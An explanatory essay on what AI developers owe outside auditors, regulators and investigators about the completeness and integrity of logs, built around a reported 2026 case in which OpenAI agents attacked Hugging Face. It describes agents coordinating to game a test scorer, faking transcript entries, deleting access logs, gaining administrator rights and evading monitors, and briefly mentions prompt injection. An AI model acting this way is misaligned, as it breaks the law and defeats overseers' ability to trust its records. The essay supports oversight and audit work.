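# What AI developers and auditors should disclose when access to logs and safety records is sought or granted

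## Safety records, who asks for them, and how they go missing

A safety record is any record that bears on how an AI system behaved or how its developer managed risk. Examples include chat logs, test scores, security alerts and the minutes of the meeting at which managers decided to release a model. Developers make most of these records for their own purposes, such as finding faults or training the next system, but outsiders want them as evidence. Courts and regulators often have little other evidence of what an AI system did, because it ran on the developer's computers and no outsider observed it.

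The outsider then depends on the developer both for the records and for knowledge of what is wrong with them. A folder of 300 logs looks the same whether 300 existed or 30,000. The developer may know that an engineer picked those 300 with a keyword search, or that the rest are due for deletion on Friday, and the outsider may have no way to learn either fact. How much of this should the developer disclose, and what does the outsider owe in return?

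### What the records are

User conversation logs contain what people typed to a chatbot and its replies. An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions such as running code or browsing the web, so it leaves a longer record. The stored record of one run of an agent is called a transcript. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a full activity log would contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any web pages or files the agent took in, its written reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, all with timestamps and identifiers.

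A broad log helps investigators find out why an agent acted as it did. Suppose an agent emails a customer file to a stranger. A web page it opened may have contained a hidden instruction to do so (a trick called prompt injection), and an investigator can discover this only if the log preserved the page as well as the email. The agent's written reasoning also helps, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

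Records of training runs cover the data, feedback, methods and computing power used to make a model, and the changes between versions. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter its users. Ezell and colleagues recount OpenAI's explanation that several changes, which each looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. An investigator could confirm the flattery from conversation logs but could not determine its cause from them.

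Test scores alone are weak evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that test results should come with the method, the test questions, the scoring rules and logs of the model's outputs. They add that an auditor may also need internal incident reports, board minutes, approval emails and decision logs.

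A single event often produces monitoring alerts, incident files and records of decisions. On June 27, 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for openings in a network, inside its research environment. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using an internal software server as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report on its agents' attack the following month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Someone investigating what the agents did needs the alert and the responders' findings, but assessing how the company managed risk requires a record of the on-call staff's advice, which may not have been written down at the time.

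The developer does not hold all of these records. Another firm, the deployer, may have built the model into its own product, and either firm can truthfully say it lacks a record that exists elsewhere. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that builds hiring software on someone else's model must show that the whole product complies with the law, yet may lack the technical information to do so because the model's maker holds it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that deployers may also be unable to monitor the context that users supply, and sometimes only the user knows which accounts and permissions the agent had.

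### Who asks, and by what right

A requester is anyone who seeks access, and there are five main kinds. Regulators rely on statute, and litigants on a court's power to order the other side to hand over evidence. Auditors, who check a company's claims against evidence, usually get access by contract. Incident investigators from outside government depend mostly on the developer's consent, as do researchers, who want to learn about AI systems in general rather than settle a particular case.

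A statute can require developers to keep records as well as give others access to them. According to Punzi and colleagues' summary, the European Union's AI Act will oblige providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation (Article 11) and maintain continuing records (Article 12). Contracts vary far more. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

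Consent is looser still, and much of the best-known outside scrutiny in 2026 has depended on it or on a voluntary agreement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, access to internal models and their raw reasoning. In July and August, OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work on its premises to study the Hugging Face attack. Around the same time, each group also placed a researcher inside OpenAI as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within a developer's premises or systems under agreed terms. OpenAI could have declined any of these arrangements. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that he could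 not tell whether the attack was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents only if they choose to.

### How the records fail the reader

The completeness of a set of records is how much of the relevant activity they contain, and their integrity is whether they have remained unaltered since they were made. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, assesses the two separately. METR estimated that its transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board, which is a finding about completeness. A reader who learned only that figure would trust the transcripts too much, because METR also estimated that over 7% of them contained actions that an agent had deliberately faked, which is a finding about integrity.

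Most losses leave the records incomplete, and the simplest kind occurs when nobody made the record. In October 2026 METR published an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic, counting models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). The monitoring system could not raise alerts on the rest, though transcripts of those runs may exist, since monitoring and logging are separate. An empty alert file can therefore mean that nothing happened or that the monitor did not cover the run. The engineers who configure the monitor probably know which, but a requester who receives only the alerts cannot tell. METR could make its estimate only because its researcher had access to internal code, documents and staff. Sometimes the absence is deliberate, as when a developer signs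 a zero-retention agreement with a business customer and by default stores none of that customer's traffic. The developer and the customer both know about the agreement, but a requester has to ask one of them.

Other records are missing because their retention period ended, which is the time a holder keeps a record before deleting it under its normal rules. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies (the terms may have changed since). Requesters can often look up these general rules because companies publish them. But only the developer is likely to know that the logs from the relevant week will be deleted in nine days, or that deletion has already stopped because of a preservation duty, which is a legal duty to keep records that may be needed as evidence.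 Longer retention periods do not fully solve the problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, warns that a six-month legal minimum for logs could run out before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker planted gradually.

Users also delete conversations. The user knows about the deletion, and the developer may keep some trace of it, perhaps a count, but not the content. A requester cannot tell from the surviving logs that anything is missing. The deletions are unlikely to be random, since a person who used a chatbot to plan a fraud has more reason than most to clear the history. A requester might recover the text from the user's device or a deployer's copy, but only after learning that it existed.

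A system reset can erase records unintentionally. Many of METR's transcripts lacked small pieces, in part because the agents ran in containers (disposable computing environments) that had restarted. A larger case involves the software server that the agents had used as a message board before the July attack. METR relays OpenAI's attestation, a formal statement on which an outside assessor may rely, that a switch to a fresh server on July 6 wiped the cache and erased the messages there. According to OpenAI's own report, the company took the compromised server offline on July 5 and preserved its storage. Both accounts may be true, since a new server can start empty while the old server's disk is kept. A reader of OpenAI's report would think to ask for the disk, but someone who read only METR's account would probably conclude that the messages were gone for good. The engineers who made the switch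 know whether a copy survives, but an outsider can't tell from a gap in the dates.

When a record has been altered, the developer may know no more about it than the requester does. An employee could edit a log, but in 2026 investigators also had to consider whether agents had done so. In the July incident, agents researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and some made a transcript display one command while a different one ran. Such a transcript is false when it is created, not altered afterwards, but METR treats both problems under integrity. METR detected no successful editing after the fact but said it could not rule it out.

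Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, found that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites through temporary mailboxes and private accounts on a scanning service, then deleted the access logs or made them inaccessible. The findings were reported by the Financial Times and in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The firm could not establish whether the agents were trying to hide their activity or work around the constraints of a test. A duty to disclose known alterations accomplishes little if the developer knows of none, but the developer can still usefully disclose whether and how it looked for them.

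Some records survive intact but never reach the reader because they fell outside the sample. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. Such a search is good at finding agents that broke in but likely to miss agents that came across the plan and stayed out of it, so it is a poor basis for saying how agents in general behaved. Whoever ran the search knows the terms, but nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit assurance. Even at the second, which involves months of work and direct evidence, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If the requester can access the full store of records, drawing a random sample from it would help.

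Redaction is the removal of information from a record or report before someone else sees it. A developer can redact the records it gives an investigator or the report the investigator publishes. OpenAI attested that METR's transcripts were unredacted, but it had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR stated on the first page that, beyond what the report noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The embedded evaluators' review that summer had stricter terms. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Public readers can't detect a redaction on their own unless someone marks it, because only the developer and any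 investigator who saw the original know what was removed.

### Which of these facts matter

A requester needs to know the material facts about a developer's records, meaning those that could change what a reasonable reader concludes from them. No developer could list every flaw in its records, and nobody would read the full list.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator asks a developer for every alert in March about a coding agent that tried to read stored passwords. The developer sends twelve genuine alerts, each of which staff had dealt with within an hour, but does not mention that the monitor was off for ten days that month. A reasonable reader would conclude that the agent tried twelve times and that the company caught every attempt. The outage is material because a reader who knew about it could conclude only that there were at least twelve attempts and that nobody knows what happened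 while the monitor was off.

Suppose an auditor reads 40,000 transcripts to estimate how often a customer-service agent quotes the wrong refund, and finds an error in 2,400, or 6%. A disk failure had destroyed three more transcripts. If all three contained errors, the rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. The loss is not material, and the auditor could sign the same report whether or not they knew about it.

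The second result depends on the question, though. If the auditor had asked whether the agent had ever revealed a customer's card number, and found no instance in the 40,000, the same disk failure would be material, because a single disclosure in the three missing transcripts would make "never" the wrong answer. This makes the test awkward for the developer to apply. The developer may not know what conclusion the requester means to draw, and the requester doesn't know about the disk failure.

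There are three main views on what a developer in this position should be required to do. The first would require it to disclose every material fact about its records, whether or not anyone asks. The second would require it only to answer an official body's questions correctly and completely. The third would let the developer and the requester set the terms of access by contract, provided that they publish the limits of what the requester could see.

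## What investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack learned about their records

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software using one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they improvised a message board and used it to work together on ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would check their transcripts for how they had reached each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

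The agents' transcripts were hard to rely on because an agent that expects someone to check its transcript has a motive to falsify it. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research used them, and on August 26 they published a long account of their findings and the problems with their data. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

### The terms

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. According to The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only there. They had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask staff for each dataset. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

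The agreement listed seven questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked to include the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, but the agreement left out some of METR's harder ones, such as how training had produced the behavior and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

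METR had also wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Without the model, nobody could rerun those agents to see whether they would do the same thing again, so the quality of the surviving records mattered more.

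OpenAI set the investigation's scope as June 26 to July 13. It explained that a model first gained administrator rights on the software server on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. The investigators' transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly all of the investigators' data came from July 7 or later, which probably explains why The Indian Express describes the scope as a single week.

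OpenAI's technical report describes several events outside those dates. It says agents wrote their first known file to the server in April and posted their first message there in May. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says the July 19 events did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. The METR and Redwood team could not examine the events outside those dates, so its report does not independently verify OpenAI's account of them.

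### How the data grew

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected and a reconstruction of part of the message board, with about 150,000 entries. After the investigators asked for more, they received about 200 further selected transcripts and a full copy of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The full copy arrived late on the last day of the visit. In their draft of August 1, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the datasets or how complete they were.

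Two days later the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They also offered to proceed with the data they had if they could clearly describe its limits. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantial additional time to reconstruct everything they had asked for. If the arrangement had not changed, the public would have received a report based on a partial sample, with its limits stated.

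During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, OpenAI explained that the roughly 285 transcripts came from a search for things such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. To test how much this search had missed, the investigators then took 15 messages about the attack from the board and looked in their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. On August 7 the investigators submitted a revised report, warning that they might be missing important events because their transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity.

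OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It sent the investigators this result on August 12 and invited them back to study a more complete set.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It used a simpler selection rule, under which a transcript had to come from one of the two models' ExploitGym runs between July 7 and 13 and contain the address of the main message board. This rule should catch even the agents that read about the attack and stayed out of it. Outsiders can also tell that it would miss agents that communicated only through other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the server. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not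 check it carefully. They also knew that some agents had exchanged files on outside services.

With about 1,300 transcripts in all, the investigators repeated their test on 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

### Which findings changed

Before the third visit, the investigators could sort the messages into basic types, such as questions and shared files, and had learned something about how agents reasoned about ethics. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The larger set let them connect almost any message to the agent that wrote it and follow what other agents did in response. They could then reconstruct the large joint projects, in which hundreds of agents divided the work of fooling the scorer.

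The investigators' misreading of one name shows how much had been missing. "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and until mid-August they thought it was a stage of a project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. A report finished on August 7 could have quoted every message accurately and still described one of the main organizers as a phase of the work.

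The investigators did not discover the faked entries in the transcripts until the third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the team found them by following up that search more closely. Extra time and better methods therefore contributed to the discovery, along with the extra data. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days.

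Even then, the investigators did not have time to redo everything. Late in the attack, agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. The early transcripts did not include the agent that started this, and the investigators never had time to look for it in the larger set.

### What remained missing or false

Most of the final transcripts still lacked a small amount of activity. METR estimated that system resets had erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board, and an unknown share of the transcripts ended too early. In one case, an agent apparently posted a message two hours after its transcript stopped. The agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but because of these gaps, the transcripts included only a bit over 90% of it.

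The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The published order of events rests partly on these estimates. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that the investigators could test the method, which proved accurate in most cases.

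The investigators found the faked entries in at least 96 transcripts. The true number is probably higher, since their search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but more skillful fakery would have been harder to detect. The investigators would have expected to see some attempts of middling skill as well, because they reasoned that agents would not have jumped from crude tests to perfect concealment. That argument seems fair, but it assumes that the AI systems that did most of the reading would have noticed such attempts.

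OpenAI's report is more reassuring. OpenAI wrote that agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate their recorded actions affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet METR found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases METR found. Anyone relying on OpenAI's statement would need to know which log it meant. The investigators could not settle the matter because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

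The copy of the message board may also differ from what agents originally posted, because OpenAI made it on July 20, a week after the attack ended. According to OpenAI's report, agents gained administrator rights over the server on July 13 and again on July 19, which probably made it feasible for them to edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board, since its searches found attempted deletions but no successful ones, and agents had little reason to delete anything. But METR had no transcripts from the July 19 intrusion, so it could not check what those agents did. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. METR gives the day of the copy but not the hour, so a reader can't tell whether the copy was made before or after that. An investigator would want to know the order in case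 disabling the storage areas deleted their contents, though it need not have.

The investigators saw only one transcript from before the server switch on July 6. OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps related to the incident from that time. OpenAI's own report describes considerable activity between June 26 and July 4, when agents installed software that let them run commands on the server and shared credentials on the message board. OpenAI classes this activity as "prior to" the incident. The attestation may well be accurate on that definition, but METR's readers do not know what OpenAI counted as critical or related.

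### What OpenAI vouched for and what it removed

The investigators noticed nothing that contradicted OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted. But the attestation does not cover activity that a reset erased or entries that an agent faked, and it would be true even if the sample of transcripts were badly chosen.

OpenAI could redact parts of the public report, but not a general description of the scope and terms of the work. When it redacted something, OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the redaction. The redaction summary statement on the first page covers the cases where they could not agree. In it, METR assures readers that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

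Even a marked redaction can keep readers from checking an estimate. METR first estimated that 7.5% of the activity was lost to resets, about twice its final figure. The investigators believe the first estimate was too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons to protect its intellectual property. Readers know that an explanation exists but must trust the investigators that it is a good one.

OpenAI also allowed the public report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' written reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other passages and used special brackets to mark the paraphrases and the parts they were unsure about. They omitted at least one passage, about whether an agent thought faking its transcript would fool the scorer, because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. Anyone who wants to dispute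 the investigators' reading of the agents' motives therefore has fewer of the original words to work with.

OpenAI's report contains even less of this evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report omitted the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference that month. METR summarized the instructions and quoted many messages, so readers can fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's report from METR's.

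### The charge that OpenAI set the terms

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and limited its scope. It quoted critics including Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators. Shlegeris said the investigation had covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify restricted access. She said outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property.

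The investigators had already acknowledged in their report that METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and that not wanting to discourage future invitations had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope. They also said OpenAI had been very forthcoming in answering questions and sharing additional data. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had supported the report's publication and would use what it had learned to improve how it supports future investigations.

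The critics are right about the scope, since OpenAI chose the dates and the agreement excluded the events that Shlegeris considered most important. OpenAI's handling of the data is easier to defend. It could have accepted the investigators' offer to publish with the limits of the early sample stated. Instead, it confirmed with a larger test that the sample was poor and then supplied a better one. But more complete records of July 7 to 13 do not resolve Shlegeris's complaint, which is about what happened afterwards.

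### The material facts

The case showed six material facts about records. OpenAI knew some of them from the start, but the investigators found others only by testing the data.

| Material fact | What it was in this case | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection method | OpenAI found the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the later 1,196 by searching for the message board's address. | OpenAI explained the first search to the investigators after they raised questions about the data. METR published both methods. |
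| Gaps | The early transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set held a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board. | METR found the early gap, and OpenAI confirmed it with a larger test. METR estimated what the final set still lacked. |
| Alteration | At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. | METR. OpenAI reported attempts at tampering but said that none it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. |
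| Date of copying | OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights. | OpenAI told the investigators the date and disclosed the administrator access in a conference talk. METR pointed out what the two facts meant for the copy. |
| Scope | The agreement covered seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. | OpenAI set the dates and gave the investigators its reasons. METR published the terms and listed what they left out. |
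| Redactions | OpenAI removed non-public details from the public report and allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. | METR, through notes in the text and the redaction summary statement. |

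## The case for a duty to volunteer every material fact

The Hugging Face investigators learned how OpenAI had chosen its first transcripts only after they questioned those transcripts, and they were specialists who had a copy of the message board to check them against. A court or small regulator with only those transcripts would probably have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

People who favor a duty to volunteer argue that a requester can ask only about faults it can imagine. The developer usually knows of the faults already, or could find out by asking an engineer, so it can disclose them with little effort. If it has to answer only the questions it receives, it benefits whenever the requester doesn't think to ask about a fault.

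The argument applies even when developers are honest. The engineer who knows that the logging software crashed in May might never meet the lawyer who hands over the logs in August. A duty to disclose material facts unasked gives the lawyer a reason to find the engineer.

Two proposals come close to this view. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information about AI systems rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's, and to rely less on the company's statements at higher levels of assurance. Their main remedy is deep access, which helps auditors find omissions but leaves them to work out where to look. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and to give independent investigators complete transcripts and interviews with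 staff. A developer with such a log would have many of the material facts ready but might still not disclose them unasked.

The law already imposes versions of this duty in other fields. Courts, for instance, expect candor from a party who seeks an order while the other side is absent. The rules for business insurance, nuclear power and company audits offer fuller models.

Suppose a developer ran its coding agent 50,000 times and knows that its software failed to record 5,000 of the runs. It gives an outside auditor all 45,000 transcripts it has. The auditor looks for runs in which the agent used a password without permission, and finds 45. An auditor who believed the set was complete would report a rate of 0.1%. But the true number could be anywhere from 45 to 5,045, or between 0.09% and about 10% of all runs. The top of that range is very unlikely, but if the software tended to fail on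 long runs, unauthorized password use may well be more common in the missing runs, because the agent had more occasions to need a password.

### Business insurance

A company that buys insurance knows far more about its own risks than the insurer does. The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* therefore puts a "duty of fair presentation" on the buyer. Before signing the contract, the buyer must disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgment about whether to take the risk and on what terms. According to the government's explanatory notes, the duty applies again at each renewal.

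Under the Act, a company knows whatever its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. It ought to know anything a reasonable search would have revealed, including a search of information its agents hold. A manager who suspected a problem and deliberately avoided confirming it counts as having known.

A buyer that does not disclose every material fact can still satisfy the duty by giving enough information to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. Unless the insurer asks, the buyer can also leave out facts that reduce the risk or that the insurer already knows or ought to know.

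To get a remedy for a breach, an insurer must show that it would otherwise have refused the contract or agreed different terms. The remedy depends partly on whether the breach was deliberate or reckless, but even an innocent breach can lead to one. Insurers' only remedy used to be to avoid the whole contract. The notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* explain that proportionate remedies have largely replaced it.

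In the example, the developer corresponds to the buyer and the auditor to the insurer. The developer would have to disclose the missing runs before the audit began, since a prudent auditor who knew about them would plan the work differently. Saying that only the logging team knew would be no excuse, because a reasonable search would include asking that team. The developer might not have to give the full figure, though. A note that "logging failed on some runs in May" could be enough to alert the auditor, who would then have to ask how many.

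The timing of the insurance duty fits less well, because the duty ends when the parties sign. Under the same rule, a developer that discovered the gap a week into the audit could stay silent until the next renewal. An AI version would need to last as long as the access does. The insurer's remedies of changing or cancelling the cover would also need replacing, since an auditor can only change or withdraw a report.

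### Nuclear power

In the United States, anyone who holds or applies for a license to run a nuclear reactor has two duties under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9, 1987). First, the information they give the NRC and any records that the law or their license requires them to keep must be complete and accurate "in all material respects". Second, when they identify information with a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security, they must tell the NRC within two working days, even if it hasn't asked.

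The rule does not define "material". It also sets no penalty, so the consequences of a breach depend on the NRC's wider powers over license holders.

If another rule required the developer to record the 5,000 missing runs, the developer would have broken the completeness duty before anyone sought access. If not, it would break the duty by giving a regulator the 45,000 transcripts as though they were the full record. The NRC's rule protects only the regulator, so an AI version would need different wording to cover an auditor the developer had hired.

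The two-day reporting duty is weaker than it looks, because a license holder breaches it only by failing to report something it has identified as significant. If the developer's engineer had filed the logging failure as an ordinary storage bug, and nobody had connected it with safety, the developer would have had no duty to report it. The insurance rule would probably cover this case, because it requires a reasonable search. One advantage of the nuclear rule is that it stops a regulator from using hindsight to punish a company for missing the importance of a fact, but it also gives a company some reason not to look too closely at its own bugs.

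### Company audits

Company audit law is the closest match to the example, because a financial auditor also works from records that someone else made. UK law gives auditors the power to ask questions and also imposes a duty to volunteer information to them.

Section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets the auditor see the company's books at any time and demand explanations from any officer or employee, but the auditor cannot demand legally privileged information. Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor an answer that is misleading "in a material particular" can go to prison for up to two years. Unjustified delay in answering is also an offence, punishable by a fine.

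The duty to volunteer comes from section 418, *Contents of directors' report*. The directors' annual report must state that each director knows of no information that the auditor needs and lacks, and has taken all the steps they ought to have taken to find such information and make sure the auditor has it. If the statement is false, a director who knew this or was reckless about it, and did not take reasonable steps to stop the board approving the report, faces up to two years in prison. The UK government's *October 2025 legislative changes* proposed to abolish the directors' report but keep this statement, moving it to just above the directors' signature on the balance sheet. The government's reason for keeping it was that it focuses directors' attention on their accountability for informing the auditor.

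Auditors also collect their own signed letter. Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), the UK Financial Reporting Council's edition of an international standard, the auditor must ask managers to confirm in writing that they have provided all relevant information and access as agreed, and that they have recorded every transaction. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, also requires the confirmation about information and access.

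The FRC explains that auditors ask managers to vouch for themselves because the other evidence alone cannot show that managers have handed over everything. AI auditors have the same problem. Under the standard, an auditor needs the letter but cannot treat it as proof, and must still gather other evidence on every point it covers. Managers may say that they are signing to the best of their knowledge and belief.

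Several rules make the letter harder to evade. Managers must date it as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, so a confirmation from the first week of the audit is not enough. It must cover the whole period under audit, even if the current managers arrived halfway through. If they refuse to sign, or the auditor doubts their integrity enough to consider the letter unreliable, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means stating publicly that they cannot give one.

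The main American rule is narrower. Rule 13b2-2, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), forbids directors and officers from making materially false statements to an auditor or leaving out a material fact if the omission makes their statements misleading. It does not require them to volunteer every material fact.

In 2003 the SEC added a ban on misleading the auditor that also covers people acting under the direction of an officer or director. It applies to anyone who "knew or should have known" that their conduct could make the accounts materially misleading. According to the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), some commenters wanted the ban to cover only people who meant to deceive. The SEC refused, but said it did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes.

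Willful violations can be crimes, as the court in *USA v. Gagalis et al* (2006) explained. The SEC also brings civil cases. In September 2022, it filed a complaint against a company's director, former chief executive and former finance chief, alleging that they had misled the auditors about possible losses from a government investigation (WilmerHale, *SEC Brings Charges Against Director and Former Executive Officers for Allegedly Lying*, 2022).

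In the example, the letter would probably be enough, because the developer could not honestly confirm that it had recorded every run. It would have to disclose the gap or refuse to sign, and a refusal would leave the auditor unable to give an opinion. Under a version of section 418, each director would also have to make reasonable inquiries before stating that the auditor had all the relevant information. The auditor could question the logging engineer, who would risk prosecution by lying.

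Under the American rule, the result would depend on the executive's wording. "These are the agent's runs from April to June" would be a half-truth, but "these are the transcripts we hold" might not be.

OpenAI's attestations to METR were an early form of such a letter, but they covered particular facts, such as whether the transcripts were unredacted. In a letter on the FRC's model, OpenAI would have confirmed that it had supplied all the relevant information it had agreed to supply. The letter would still not have covered the July 19 intrusion, because managers confirm only what the agreed terms include.

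### Whether developers can tell what is material

Insurance law and audit law both require a company to disclose what a particular reader needs. This works in insurance partly because the trade has long experience of what insurers want. The Insurance Act says that a material fact may include anything that people in the relevant line of insurance and business would generally expect a fair presentation to cover. AI auditing has very little shared understanding of this kind, so an engineer who sees dozens of small logging faults a month may have no idea which ones a prudent AI auditor would care about.

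The UK Parliament has already removed this duty for consumers buying insurance. They used to have to tell an insurer anything that would influence a prudent insurer's judgment. Now they only have to take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions fully and accurately, according to *The Duty of Fair Presentation* (2024) from CILA, the professional institute for loss adjusters. Someone buying car insurance is poorly placed to guess what an insurer wants to know. A leading AI developer with its own lawyers is much more like a business buyer, but a ten-person firm that has built a hiring tool on someone else's model is closer to the consumer. Imposing the same duty on both would probably be a mistake.

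For the larger developers, requesters could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance what they consider material. The FRC's standard allows auditors to give managers a threshold for the letter, so managers need not worry about trivial errors. An AI auditor might ask to hear about any gap affecting more than 1% of runs, and about smaller gaps if the missing runs were not a random sample. The threshold would have to change with what the auditor is investigating. In doubtful cases, a developer could disclose enough to prompt a question, as the Insurance Act permits.

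The six material facts from the Hugging Face investigation, from selection method to redactions, would also make a reasonable starting list. All six are about records, and a developer can usually recognize them without predicting what the requester will conclude. Materiality is much harder to judge if the duty extends to every fact about how dangerous a model is, because experts disagree about which facts are evidence of danger.

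### Disclosure in bulk

A developer that fears punishment for leaving something out may send everything. In the example, it could add 900 pages of bug reports to the transcripts and mention the logging failure on page 612. The auditor might then never find the gap, even though the developer had disclosed it.

The Insurance Act deals with this by regulating the form of disclosure as well as its content. A buyer must present the facts in a way that would be reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer. The explanatory notes say that Parliament aimed this requirement at "data dumps" of undigested information, and that a very brief or cryptic presentation would probably fail too. The mention on page 612 would therefore breach the duty even if every word were true. The insurer must sometimes ask questions, and it cannot complain that the buyer left out something readily available in the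 insurer's own files. The notes record Parliament's intentions and don't show that businesses now write clearer presentations.

Audit law relies more on the signed letter. If a manager has to confirm in that letter that the company recorded every transaction, a false confirmation is still false however many other documents the auditor receives.

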